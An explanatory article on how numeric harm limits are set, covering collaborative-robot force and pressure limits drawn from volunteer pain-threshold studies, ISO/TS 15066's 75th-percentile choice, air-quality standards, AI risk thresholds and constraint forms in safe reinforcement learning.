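# How numeric harm budgets are chosen, from robot contact limits to constrained reinforcement learning

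## What a numeric harm budget is

A numeric harm budget is the maximum amount of a measured harm that a machine may cause per event, per episode of operation or per period of time. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, lets an industrial robot that works beside people press a trapped hand with up to 140 newtons (N), about the weight of a 14-kilogram load. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, allowed their simulated robots an average of 25 time steps with an unsafe interaction per episode of 1,000 steps. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on the AI models trained with the most computing power, counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to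 property.

The 140 N limit applies to each contact separately. The limit of 25 is an average across episodes, so a robot may go far above it in one episode if it stays low enough in others. California's threshold of 50 victims only determines which risks the largest developers must assess and plan for, and does not permit accidents with fewer victims.

### The choices behind the number

Anyone who sets a harm budget has to pick a quantity to measure, and the obvious one may miss part of the harm. DGUV limits both force and pressure, because a sharp edge can hurt with little force, while a padded robot arm can put little pressure on the skin and still overload the tissue beneath. Designers of simulations have more freedom. In *CRAX* (2026), a collection of test environments for robots that learn by trial and error, some violations add a fixed amount to the harm counted against the budget,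 such as when the robot breaks a speed limit. A fixed amount for collisions would count a graze the same as a crash. Other violations add more as they get worse, such as when the robot climbs further above a permitted height.

A harm budget also depends on the worst outcome that the budget-setter will tolerate. DGUV sets its pressure limits at the onset of pain. Its force limits come from a review of the injury literature and refer to injuries below grade 1, "minor", on the Abbreviated Injury Scale that trauma doctors use. The entry for a single hand therefore uses two standards for what a worker may have to put up with. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* states that the insurers first specify a permitted severity and then look for the forces and pressures that correspond to it.

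People differ in how easily they hurt, so whoever sets a limit has to decide whom to protect. A distribution describes such differences by giving the possible values and how often each occurs. A probability distribution gives the probability of each possible outcome. A percentile is a point on a distribution. The 75th percentile, or third quartile, is the value that three quarters of the measurements do not exceed. DGUV took its pressure limits from the third quartile of the pain thresholds in a study of 100 people. About three quarters of those thresholds lay at or below the limit, so most of the volunteers would already feel the beginning of pain at a contact that reaches the limit and still complies.

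The primary standards in American air-quality law must protect the most sensitive groups in the population, according to the National Research Council's *Air Quality Management in the United States* (2004). The Environmental Protection Agency's list of those standards, the *NAAQS Table*, names asthmatics, children and the elderly. A robot contact limit based on the same principle would be near the bottom of the distribution of pain thresholds, perhaps at the 5th percentile.

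A harm budget also needs a rule for adding up harm over events, time and places. The Environmental Protection Network (2019), a group of former EPA staff, splits an air standard into four parts: the indicator (the pollutant that officials measure), the averaging time, the form (the statistic that they compare with the limit, such as a count of exceedances) and the level. The EPA's level for carbon monoxide is 9 parts per million over eight hours. If the same level applied to a yearly average, it would allow some eight-hour periods with much higher concentrations.

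*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects choices of this kind from other industries. Aviation regulators count risk per flight-hour, and nuclear regulators count it per reactor-year. For American nuclear plants, the limit on individual risk covers people within 1 mile, and the limit on societal risk covers the population within 50 miles. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total hardly changed, but an operator can now offset a high risk from debris with a low risk from blast.

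If a harm already occurs without the machine, whoever sets the budget must also choose a baseline, the level from which to count. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to count only the increase and to state it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would kill far more people than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes AI developers who measure added risk from different baselines, including human performance, so two companies can report the same "marginal risk" and mean different things.

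The remaining element is a margin for error. The American air standards must include "an adequate margin of safety", but that phrase doesn't specify a number. DGUV calls its force limits "sufficiently conservative" and adds that further research is in preparation. According to Koessler and colleagues, the margin depends on whether the person setting the limit is more concerned about stopping some harmless activity with a strict limit or allowing some harmful activity with a loose one.

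### Three forms of budget

Reinforcement learning provides the most exact definitions of the forms a budget can take. In this branch of AI, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where reward is a number the designer attaches to good results. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. Its policy gives the probability of each available action in every state. An episode is one run from start to end, such as a delivery robot's working day. To deal with harm, the designer adds a second number, the cost, and totals it separately from the reward. The totals vary by chance between episodes, so researchers usually work with the expected total, which is the average over very many episodes.

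Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven kinds of constraint. Two of them, together with the price that many training methods put on cost, give the basic forms:

- A cap on each event. The cost of every single step must stay at or below a level: cₜ ≤ d for every step t, without exception.
- A limit on an expected total. The average sum over an episode of n steps must stay at or below a level: E[c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ] ≤ d, where E stands for the expected value.
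- A price per unit of harm. The agent maximises E[total reward − λ × total cost], where λ (lambda) is the reward it forfeits for each unit of cost. Nothing is off limits if it pays well enough.

A hypothetical delivery robot shows how much these can differ. It earns €1 per delivery. Its maker scores brushing against a pedestrian as 1 point of harm and knocking one down as 100, and the robot can follow any of three policies.

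| Policy | Deliveries per day | Contacts with people | Worst single contact | Expected harm per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded street, slowly | 40 | 12 brushes a day on average | 1 point | 12 points |
| Cycle path, fast | 50 | a knock-down on 1 day in 50 | 100 points | 2 points |
| Back streets | 25 | none | 0 points | 0 points |

Suppose the maker caps each contact at 5 points. This rules out the cycle path, and of the remaining options, the crowded street earns the most. The robot can then brush a dozen pedestrians every day and stay within its budget, because the cap doesn't limit the total harm.

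A limit of 3 points on the expected daily total rules out the crowded street but allows the cycle path, which is the most lucrative choice left. The robot therefore takes the cycle path and knocks somebody down about seven times a year.

If the maker instead charges €20 per point, the crowded street loses €200 a day (40 − 240), the cycle path makes €10 (50 − 40) and the back streets make €25, so the robot takes the back streets and touches nobody. But this result depends on what customers pay. If they start to pay €2 per delivery, the cycle path makes €60 a day and the back streets make €50, so the robot switches to the cycle path and the knock-downs return, even though the charge is still €20 per point.

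OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the test environments that Ray and colleagues built, describes the same problem with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the designer fixes the fine and the trips pay enough, the car may profit from driving recklessly. OpenAI's remedy is to fix the acceptable collision rate and let the training procedure raise the fine until the car meets that rate. Ray and colleagues also favor this approach because a designer cannot work out before training which penalty will produce which level of safety. Too small a penalty yields an unsafe agent, and too large a penalty may yield one that learns nothing.

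A limit on an expected total also has a weakness. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that such a limit treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. On the cycle path, one knock-down counts as much as a hundred brushes, a ratio the maker set, perhaps without much thought, when writing the scores. Limiting a percentile instead would not necessarily help. The cycle path causes no harm on 98 days out of 100, so the 95th percentile of its daily harm is zero, while the 99th is 100 points.

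Designers can limit the probability of harm directly, for example by allowing a knock-down on at most 1 day in 100, which would rule out the cycle path. A limit on the expected total also limits this probability. If the expected number of knock-downs per day is 0.02, the chance of at least one cannot exceed 2%. But a limit on the probability does not keep the expected total equally low. A robot that gets stuck in a crowd on 1 day in 100 and then hits 50 people has a 1% chance of doing harm on any given day, but an expected 0.5 hits per day. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in general, a suitable limit on expected cost is sufficient to limit the probability of harm, but the two limits are not equivalent.

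A stricter variant requires the total to stay within the limit in every episode rather than on average. Wachi and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a cap that shrinks as the agent uses up its allowance. With a limit of 3 points per day, the robot could work the crowded street until its third brush and then retreat to the back streets, which none of the earlier budgets led it to do. Wachi and colleagues also note that constraints that must always hold tend to give more safety and less reward than constraints on an average.

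### Measuring harm and accepting it

The table above shows what harm follows if the robot behaves in this way. This is a factual matter, and with enough test drives an engineer could check every entry except the scores. Whether 2 points a day is acceptable is a value judgment that more test drives can't settle.

The size of a risk is easy to confuse with its acceptability because of the technical vocabulary. In many disciplines, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "risk" means the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by its severity, such as the expected number of deaths. This usage entered risk analysis with an American study of reactor safety in 1975. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson accepts that this product can measure the size of a risk but denies that it measures how acceptable the risk is. Someone who seeks a fortune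 by endangering only themselves may create exactly as much risk as someone who does so by endangering a stranger, but most people judge the two differently. A pedestrian who gets nothing from the robot's deliveries could likewise argue that the size of the risk doesn't settle whether it is acceptable.

Some limits come from the facts alone. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. The battery sets that limit, so nobody has to justify it. But people have to choose how many bumps are tolerable. Ray and colleagues call their cost threshold "a human-selected hyperparameter", meaning a setting that a person picks before training starts, and the *CRAX* environments let users change the bound to make a task harder or easier. On Safety Gymnasium, a later benchmark, the limit is 25 in *Stochastic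 Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and 0 for the methods that *SB-TRPO* (2025) compares. Legislators also choose limits. An analysis for the California Assembly describes an earlier version of the state's AI bill that set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 100 people dead or seriously injured.

Such numbers need not be arbitrary, and a machine's maker still faces the question if it leaves the number out. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release an AI system, and that setting a limit in advance makes it harder to accept whatever estimate they later get. They also recognize that when a product can go ahead only if its estimated risk is within the limit, its maker has a reason to produce a low estimate. A judgement about values can then distort the measurement that should have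 informed it.

Evidence therefore has to match the question. Researchers can find out where pain begins by pressing a plunger against volunteers' hands, and an accident record can show whether a robot hurts people as rarely as its maker predicted. Neither can establish how much pain a worker should bear for a faster production line. A standards committee can settle that by vote, but the vote won't make the force measurements more accurate. Public risk statistics are harder to classify, because they record the dangers people live with, and a regulator who reads them as a record of what people accept is adding a judgement to the data.

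## Volunteer experiments on the onset of pain

To find where pain begins, researchers press a probe against a volunteer's body with slowly rising force until the volunteer signals that it has started to hurt. The force at that moment is the volunteer's pain threshold for that spot. In *Kollaborierende Roboter*, Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014) report the University of Mainz experiment from which DGUV took its pressure limits. DGUV's earlier, provisional limits came from a literature search, and the Mainz team describes the biomechanical knowledge available at the time as limited.

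### How the apparatus finds a threshold

*Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019) describes how the Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg, used an algometer, a machine that presses on the skin, to imitate clamping, or quasi-static contact, in which a body part is trapped and the load persists. Straps and vacuum cushions hold the volunteer's arm or leg still while a supervisor turns a hand crank, which drives a rod towards a marked spot on the skin. The volunteer holds a switch with three settings, and the crank moves the rod forward only when the switch is in the middle one. When the pressure turns into slight pain, the volunteer pushes the switch to its last setting and the rod springs back.

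The usual probe is an aluminium block with a face of 14 by 14 mm and rounded edges. A sensor in the machine measures the total force, while a thin film on the block measures how that force spreads over the contact area. The highest reading on the film is the peak pressure, which can be far above the average. In the Mainz study, the median force at the pad of the index finger was 58 N. Spread evenly over the face of the block, that force would produce a pressure of about 30 newtons per square centimetre (N/cm²), but the median peak pressure was 185 N/cm².

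An impact, or transient contact, ends too quickly for a switch to be useful. The Magdeburg team instead swings a weighted pendulum against the same spot repeatedly, a little faster each time, until the volunteer says "stop". In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (2022), Behrens, Pliske and colleagues raised the speed in steps of 0.05 metres per second, or 0.01 for the head, up to 1.25 metres per second.

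This procedure yields interval-censored data, so the experimenters know only the interval in which the threshold lies. If a blow of 90 N doesn't hurt and the next one, of 100 N, does, they record the midpoint, 95 N. If the first blow hurts, they record half its force. If even the fastest swing causes no pain, they record its force, which underestimates the threshold by an unknown amount.

### The Mainz measurements

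The Mainz team tested 100 healthy adults between 18 and 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metal workers. An automatic algometer pressed on 29 sites from the forehead to the calf, in three rounds. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* gives results for two of the sites as examples:

| Site | Quantity | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
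| Chewing muscle | Force (N) | 9 | 15 | 26 |
| Chewing muscle | Peak pressure (N/cm²) | 34 | 66 | 182 |
| Index finger pad, non-dominant hand | Force (N) | 35 | 58 | 102 |
| Index finger pad, non-dominant hand | Peak pressure (N/cm²) | 84 | 185 | 341 |

At both sites, the force at the 90th percentile was about three times the force at the 10th. The peak pressures varied more, by a factor of four at the finger and five at the jaw. Most of this variation came from differences between volunteers.

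The team made 12,047 measurements and found 16 haematomas (bruises), all minimal, or about one in 750. They occurred in ten people, at the pelvis, thigh or calf, and only from the second round on, so repeated pressure on the same spot may have contributed. DGUV concludes that the pain threshold is a safe limit for clamping at the tested sites in healthy people. That conclusion is fair if "safe" allows for an occasional small bruise.

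### Differences between people

Men had higher thresholds than women at Mainz. Behrens and colleagues built this difference into a statistical model, using about 29,000 observations from 112 people at 28 sites. They found that a log-logistic distribution fitted most of their data best. In such a distribution, most values cluster together and a long tail extends towards the high ones. For a group in which x is the share of men, from 0 to 1, the share of people with a threshold at or below y is

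F(y) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(ln y − β₀ − β₁x) / α])

The parameter β₀ sets the general level of the thresholds at a site, β₁ the difference between the sexes and α the spread. For any percentile q, written as a fraction, the equation can be turned round:

y = exp(β₀ + β₁x) × (q / (1 − q))^α

When a foam disc 30 mm across clamps the thigh, the team's estimates are β₀ = 4.39, β₁ = 0.38 and α = 0.29. These give a median threshold of about 81 N for women and 118 N for men. At the 75th percentile, the thresholds are 111 N and 162 N. The model assumes that the men's threshold at every percentile is the women's multiplied by the same constant, here exp(0.38), or about 1.46.

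Sex had a statistically significant effect in 45 of the 96 combinations of site, load and probe the team examined. Three of those 45 results are for the chest muscle, which the team tested only on men, so they can't reflect a sex difference. The model includes no difference between the sexes at the fingertips or on the face. Small group sizes may partly explain this. Behrens and colleagues cite an earlier analysis according to which a study needs at least 41 men and 41 women to have a 70% chance of detecting the difference. Their largest group had 28 men and 13 women.

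The 29,000 observations also make the estimates look more precise than they are, because each volunteer supplied many of them. Only 19 people had their foreheads clamped with the foam disc. The model's estimate of the 75th percentile for that test is 107 N, with a 95% confidence interval from 59 to 211 N.

Studies disagree on whether pain thresholds differ by occupation. Metal workers tested at Mainz had higher thresholds. Behrens and Pliske at first wanted blue-collar workers to make up at least 30% of their volunteers, but dropped this requirement after finding no significant difference between industrial workers and others. Neither result can show whether manual work raises the threshold or whether people who mind pain less are more likely to take such jobs.

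The effect of age is also unclear, though it was minor at Mainz. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, clamped 15 sites on 90 Korean men aged 20 to 50, using a probe of the same size as the Mainz block. The men under 30 had lower thresholds at every site, by 3% to 33%. But Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, cite several studies in which older people had the lower thresholds. Park and colleagues tested only 30 men over 30 and none over 50, so their trend is weak evidence about workers near retirement.

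Korean men with a body mass index above 25 had thresholds 32% higher at the shoulder joint and 27% higher at the neck muscle, but 15% lower at the back of the hand, than the other Korean men in the study.

People seem to be fairly consistent about when pressure becomes pain, at least within one session, so imprecise judgment probably doesn't explain all this variation. Lucas and colleagues repeated each measurement three times. The repeats had an intraclass correlation of 0.926, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and a volunteer's readings typically varied by about 14% around their mean. That is small compared with the threefold range of forces at Mainz.

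### Impacts and the shape of the probe

A brief blow has to be harder than a slow squeeze before it hurts. Behrens and colleagues found that, at the 75th percentile, the threshold for impacts was on average 1.8 times the threshold for squeezing with the foam disc, measured as force, and 2.8 times with the aluminium block, measured as peak pressure. The ratio varied considerably between sites, ranging from 1.4 to 5.6 with the block.

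Whether the body is free to move also matters. The Magdeburg team strapped its volunteers in place, while Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, let the body part swing back, as it might on a factory floor. They tested 37 men aged 19 to 32 at the deltoid muscle of the upper arm and at the thigh, using a pendulum of about 13 kg at speeds that started at 0.8 metres per second and rose to at most 2. Each man was struck with an aluminium wedge with an edge radius of 5 mm and an aluminium cylinder with a radius of 40 mm.

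| Site | Wedge, free to move (N) | Cylinder, free to move (N) | Foam disc, strapped (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deltoid | 168 | 272 | 115 |
| Thigh | 255 | 311 | 204 |

The table gives 75th percentiles. The last column comes from the Magdeburg study, for a group that was 70% men. Even the hard wedge caused pain only at a higher force than the soft disc did, which suggests that strapping lowers the threshold considerably. But the two experiments also differ in the sex of the volunteers and the material and shape of the striking surface, so the table can't isolate the effect of the straps. The film for measuring pressure failed during these fast impacts, and the team discarded its data. According to the paper's text, the deltoid tolerated more force than the thigh, but the medians and quartiles in its tables show the reverse.

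Lucas and colleagues varied only the size of the probe, clamping six sites on the arms and hands of 11 men with aluminium blocks 7, 14 and 24 mm across. At every site, the medium block needed the most force to cause pain, although one would expect the large block to need more because it spreads the load. Just above the elbow, the mean pain thresholds were 20 N for the small block, 64 N for the medium and 32 N for the large.

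The team then numbed the skin with an anaesthetic cream to separate skin pain from pain in the muscle and bone beneath. The thresholds rose significantly for the small and large blocks but stayed about the same for the medium one. Expectation or practice could have raised the thresholds, because the numbed tests came after the others, the operator knew which tests were numbed, and there was no placebo cream. However, either effect should also have raised the threshold for the medium block. The team suspects that the medium block marks a transition between loading the skin and loading deeper tissue, but leaves the mechanism to further research.

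The finding matters because the earlier studies treated the medium block as standard. If the finding holds in more people, the forces those studies report may be too high for robot parts of other sizes. However, the group included only eleven men. The same laboratory had earlier measured a mean of 38 N with the same block at the same site in six men and five women, compared with 64 N in this group.

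### From first pain to the limit of endurance

Most of these experiments stop when pain begins. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact*, Han, Park and colleagues (2022) continued past that point. They clamped 29 sites on 40 Korean men aged 20 to 29 and recorded when pressure became painful and when the volunteer could bear no more or felt that injury might follow. To make the second measurement less subjective, the experimenters also compared the volunteer's face with a standard chart of pained expressions.

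The men could bear much more force than it took to cause pain. At the chewing muscle, the third quartile was 36 N for the onset of pain and 110 N for the most they could bear. At the index finger pad of the non-dominant hand, it was 157 N and 529 N. Some volunteers had red or bruised skin afterwards. A day or two later, most still felt some pain at the lowest neck vertebra and the breastbone, but only when someone pressed there. A specialist judged that nobody needed hospital treatment.

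Han and colleagues say that no skin reaction reached grade 3 on their scale, the level of severe reddening or purple spots, but the captions to their example photographs assign grade 3 to two cases. The men recovered, but the discrepancy matters if the study is used as evidence that loads well above the onset of pain rarely injure. Whether a limit should be based on pain or on injury depends partly on such evidence.

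### Why the measured pressures disagree

Several teams have used the 14 mm block at the same sites, so their results should be similar. Behrens and Pliske tested a control group of 11 people to check their procedure against the Mainz study. The table shows the third quartile of peak pressure at the onset of pain, in N/cm², for both of these studies and the two Korean clamping studies. The Mainz figures are rounded to the nearest ten.

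| Site | Mainz, 100 adults | Magdeburg, 11 adults | Korea, 90 men aged 20–50 | Korea, 40 men aged 20–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 110 | 124 | 61 |
| Back of the hand | 190 | 175 | 234 | 148 |
| Shin | 220 | 210 | 145 | 87 |
| Palm | 260 | 67 | 119 | 88 |
| Thigh muscle | 250 | 78 | 94 | 71 |
| Inner elbow | 180 | 70 | 78 | 59 |
| Abdominal muscle | 140 | 40 | 91 | 39 |

The sites match only approximately because Park and colleagues used different landmarks to locate some of them. The table omits their "index finger pad" because they describe it as being at a joint on the back of the finger.

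The Mainz and Magdeburg pressures nearly agree where bone lies just under the skin, as at the forehead, the back of the hand and the shin. Over softer tissue, the Mainz pressures are about two and a half to four times as high, although the two groups of volunteers reported pain at similar forces. At the chewing muscle, the median force was 15 N in Mainz and 14 N in Magdeburg, and the corresponding peak pressures were 66 and 26 N/cm². At the index finger pad, the median forces were 58 and 47 N, and the peak pressures were 185 and 53 N/cm². Most of the disagreement therefore probably comes from how the teams measured pressure or processed the readings.

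The film is the most likely cause. It has to bend over the rounded edges of the block and leaves gaps in the readings at the corners, which both teams filled with estimates from neighbouring readings. Behrens and colleagues began a computer simulation to check such estimates but ran out of money before finishing it.

Behrens and Pliske do not believe the Mainz pressures reflect people's pain thresholds, and they recommend their own figures instead. Korean data from Park and colleagues give them some support. Park and colleagues tested only men and told them to stop when the pain reached 4 to 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, which they illustrated as half the worst pain of shutting a toe in a door. Both choices should raise the thresholds, yet over soft tissue their pressures are still far below those from Mainz. This is a good reason to doubt the Mainz values, but a weaker reason to replace them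 with Behrens and Pliske's figures, which come from 11 people.

A labelling problem also complicates the comparison. In a 2019 journal article, Melia and colleagues presented the Mainz peak pressures as 80th percentiles. Behrens and colleagues noticed that the numbers are identical to the 90th percentiles in the Mainz team's 2014 report, and concluded that the journal's label is probably wrong. A reader who trusts the label would compare the Mainz 90th percentile with another laboratory's 80th and overestimate the gap. Behrens and colleagues therefore used their own model to calculate 90th percentiles for a group with 57% men, as in Mainz.

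### Consent, insurance and the neck

Experiments that deliberately cause pain need safeguards. In Magdeburg, candidates attended a meeting with a scientist and a physician and then had a week to sign up. Physicians examined everyone selected, and volunteers could refuse to sign the consent form without giving a reason. The university's ethics committee approved each study. An insurer covered the volunteers against injury and, according to Behrens and Pliske, had nothing to pay out between 2015 and 2019.

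The physicians also set the order of the tests. The team began with the arms and legs, which withstand loads well, and moved on to the head and trunk only after the first results showed that pain starts at forces far below those that cause severe injury. It did not test the chest muscle in women, out of respect for personal boundaries.

The physicians prohibited all clamping and impact tests on the neck muscle because nerves that control vital functions run close to it. They feared that a load there could make a volunteer briefly lose consciousness and fall. Other ethics boards allowed clamping there. The Mainz team and the researchers in both Korean clamping studies pressed on the neck muscle, and Han and colleagues did so up to the limit of what the men could bear.

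The Magdeburg researchers had to estimate the value for the neck. In 2019 they assumed that the neck resembles the chewing muscle and multiplied that muscle's figure by 1.1, which gave about 30 N/cm² for clamping at the 75th percentile. In 2022 they multiplied the figure for the temple by 1.2, which gives about 65 N/cm². The second estimate is more than twice the first, mainly because it starts from a different part of the body. Direct measurements at the neck were higher still, at 73 and 134 N/cm² in the two Korean studies and 140 N/cm² in Mainz.

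The Korean hospital board that reviewed the 2024 impact study first asked for changes to the exclusion criteria, recruitment advertisements and insurance. The researchers themselves ruled out the hand and pelvis, where a blow might break a protruding bone. They capped the pendulum's speed based on earlier tests on the skin of miniature pigs. They saw reddened skin in two cases and no bruises.

Park and colleagues tried their machine on a dummy first and excluded every site on the face except the forehead. A dermatologist examined 4,050 photographs of the volunteers' skin. Dents and redness were common, and the worst damage was four scratches. No volunteer reported marks that lasted until the next day.

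### People and situations outside the experiments

The same safeguards limit how far the results apply to everyone else. The 2024 impact study excluded people with diabetes, high blood pressure, asthma or disorders of the muscles and joints, among other conditions. Many people with these conditions work in factories. DGUV warns that the Mainz thresholds do not readily transfer to people who are ill, and none of the studies shows whether such people would feel pain sooner or bruise more easily.

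None of the teams tested children either. The robots in these studies are mostly industrial, but Park and colleagues also wanted to inform safety standards for robots in education, entertainment and medicine, and they tested only men between 20 and 50.

Even on a healthy adult, the 28 or 29 sites cover very little of the body, so a robot is unlikely to hit a worker exactly on one of them. Sensitivity can change substantially within a small area, so Behrens and colleagues regard their results as valid only for the exact spots they tested.

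Surprise is hard to reproduce in volunteer experiments. The Magdeburg volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones that played nature sounds, so that they couldn't tell when a blow was about to land and tense their muscles. They still knew that one was coming and that they could end the test with a word. A worker whose hand is caught between a gripper and a table has neither that warning nor that assurance. A volunteer's reaction time also affects the measured threshold. Lucas and colleagues increased the force by about 5 N per second, so a volunteer who took half a second to move the switch would add 2.5 N to the reading. That is trivial for a threshold of 100 N, but it is an eighth of the 20 N they measured with the small block above the elbow.

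In the laboratory, volunteers receive three squeezes at least 45 seconds apart, or a short series of blows about 5 seconds apart. Behrens and colleagues found no clear evidence in earlier research that such short series change the pain threshold. No team has tested whether it changes for a worker who gets the same bump on the same knuckle every day for months. The late appearance of the Mainz bruises suggests that this would be worth testing.

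Fear may also affect the pain threshold, since emotional state affects how people perceive pain. The volunteers had met the researchers, undergone a medical examination and held the switch themselves, and it is unclear how much a frightened person's threshold would differ from theirs. Lucas and colleagues had each volunteer fill in a questionnaire about their emotional state before and after every test, and plan to publish the answers separately.

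## From pain measurements to robot contact limits

The International Organization for Standardization turned the Mainz measurements into limits for industry in ISO/TS 15066, its technical specification for collaborative robots (ISO, 2016). The specification's table sets clamping limits on pressure for 29 spots on the body and on force for the 12 regions that contain them. A multiplier converts these into limits for a brief bump. A robot has to stay within the force and pressure limits at the same time. DGUV printed the same table in its guide, with notes on where the numbers came from.

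### Limits before 2016

Designers had much less guidance before this table existed. The 2006 edition of ISO 10218-1, ISO's safety standard for industrial robots, let a robot work among people if the static force at its tool stayed within 150 N or its power within 80 watts. Power is force times speed, so a robot that pushes with 150 N reaches 80 watts at about 0.53 metres per second. The same figures applied to the whole body, although 150 N is more than twice the present limit for the face. The 2011 edition dropped both figures and relied on each manufacturer's risk assessment. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) complain in *New standards for industrial robots* that the 2011 edition often gave manufacturers no indication of which measures to take.

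Some researchers borrowed the Head Injury Criterion from car-crash testing, where engineers calculate it from the acceleration of a dummy's head. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger report in *Requirements for Safe Robots* that two early studies entered the acceleration in metres per second squared instead of multiples of gravity. The criterion raises acceleration to the power of 2.5, so this mistake makes the result about 300 times too high.

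In Japan, Yoji Yamada and colleagues instead studied how much pain people tolerate from a machine, and their 1996 and 1997 papers became a source for later limits. Germany's accident insurers issued their first list of limits in 2009. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes the older values as guideline figures from publications and random laboratory tests.

### One table, two kinds of harm

DGUV's notes give a separate origin for each type of number in the table:

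| Number | Source | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping pressure | Mainz study of 100 adults | Third quartile of the pain thresholds |
| Clamping force | DGUV's review of 180 publications | Injuries below grade 1 |
| Multiplier of 2 for a brief bump | Papers by Yamada and colleagues (1997) and by Mewes and Mauser (2003) | Higher tolerance of short loads |

The grade in the second row is from the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which rates each injury by its threat to life, as 1 (minor), 2 (moderate), 3 (serious), 4 (severe), 5 (critical) or 6 (maximal). A bruise or a shallow cut counts as grade 1, so a contact that stays below that grade should leave at most marks too slight to rate. The scale doesn't measure pain, so a contact can hurt a good deal and still score below 1.

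The table therefore bases its pressure limits on pain and its force limits on injury. DGUV's account of the medical requirements describes a different rule, under which the limit is either the pain threshold or the onset of injury (swelling or a small bruise), depending on the collision risk of the particular workplace. In the table, the criterion depends on the shape of the robot, because a sharp edge tends to reach the pressure limit first and a padded arm the force limit. A worker thus has some protection from pain if an edge pins a hand to the bench, but only protection from injury if a padded arm does. DGUV gives no reason for this difference.

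The Magdeburg experiments show how much the two criteria can differ. Behrens and Pliske clamped volunteers with a foam disc, which reasonably approximates a padded robot. The table compares the official force limits with the forces at which the volunteers first felt pain.

| Site | Force limit (N) | Median pain onset (N) | Third quartile (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoulder joint | 210 | 52 | 69 |
| Lowest neck vertebra | 150 | 33 | 53 |
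| Chest muscle | 140 | 45 | 64 |
| Abdominal muscle | 110 | 36 | 63 |
| Chewing muscle | 65 | 22 | 51 |
| Palm, dominant hand | 140 | 120 | 192 |
| Shin | 130 | 111 | 146 |

At the shoulder joint, the neck vertebra and the chest muscle, the highest pain threshold that the team recorded was below the official limit, so everyone they tested at those sites would have felt pain before a robot exceeded the limit. At the palm and the shin, the limit falls between the median and the third quartile of pain thresholds, so a limit meant to prevent injury is stricter there than one based on the third quartile of pain. The force limits evidently don't represent the same level of discomfort across the body. It is hard to tell whether they represent the same level of injury, because nobody has measured the onset of injury at most of these sites.

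### Doubling the limits for a bump

ISO/TS 15066 treats a contact as transient if it lasts less than half a second. For transient contacts, it allows twice the force and pressure it allows for clamping, except on the skull, forehead and face, where the limits don't increase. DGUV calls the factor of two "sufficiently conservative" because the older papers report factors of at least two and usually more.

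Behrens and Elkmann (2019), in *From Head to Toe*, were less confident in that literature. They searched more than 800 sources for impact studies that used volunteers, had ethical approval and caused nothing worse than a bruise, and judged that there were too few to set limits. Their overview of the ISO table lists only the clamping pressures as verified by volunteer studies.

Later measurements support the doubling for pressure better than for force. When Behrens and Pliske divided their impact limits by their clamping limits, the force ratios ranged from 1.1 to 2.8. The ratio was under 2 at 14 of the 25 sites below the head where they measured both limits, and only 1.3 at the deltoid muscle of the upper arm. The team strapped its volunteers in place, so the real ratios may be higher, but the factor of two still isn't clearly conservative for force.

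### The choice of the 75th percentile

The pressure limit for the index finger pad of the non-dominant hand is 270 N/cm², almost 50% higher than the 185 N/cm² at which the median volunteer in Mainz felt pain. A robot pressing at the limit would therefore hurt about three people in four. A limit at the 10th percentile, 84 N/cm², would hurt only about one in ten, but it would be less than a third of the present limit.

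A limit at the third quartile of pain onset allows contact that hurts most people, although the pain at the limit should be slight for those whose thresholds lie just below it. This doesn't match how the industry has presented the specification. According to *Robotiq Explains ISO/TS 15066*, an article on a robotics trade association's website, one of the specification's fundamental ideas is that accidental contact should inflict no pain.

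A single limit can also protect women less than men. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens and colleagues proposed new limits at the 75th percentile for a workforce that is 70% male. Their model and estimates for clamping the thigh with the foam disc give a limit of about 145 N, at which the model predicts that 67% of men and 88% of women would already feel pain. A committee that wanted to give women the same protection as men would have to choose a lower limit or a different percentile.

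None of the documents that report the choice of the 75th percentile gives a reason for it. DGUV's guide states only that the pressures correspond to the third quartile. In its summary of the Mainz project, DGUV writes that specific values "were selected from the data distribution" for standardization. *Occupational Safety in Collaborative Robot Applications* (Zimmermann, 2024), a presentation from the insurers' research institute, repeats the 75th percentile without explaining it. Behrens and colleagues adopted it because ISO/TS 15066 uses it.

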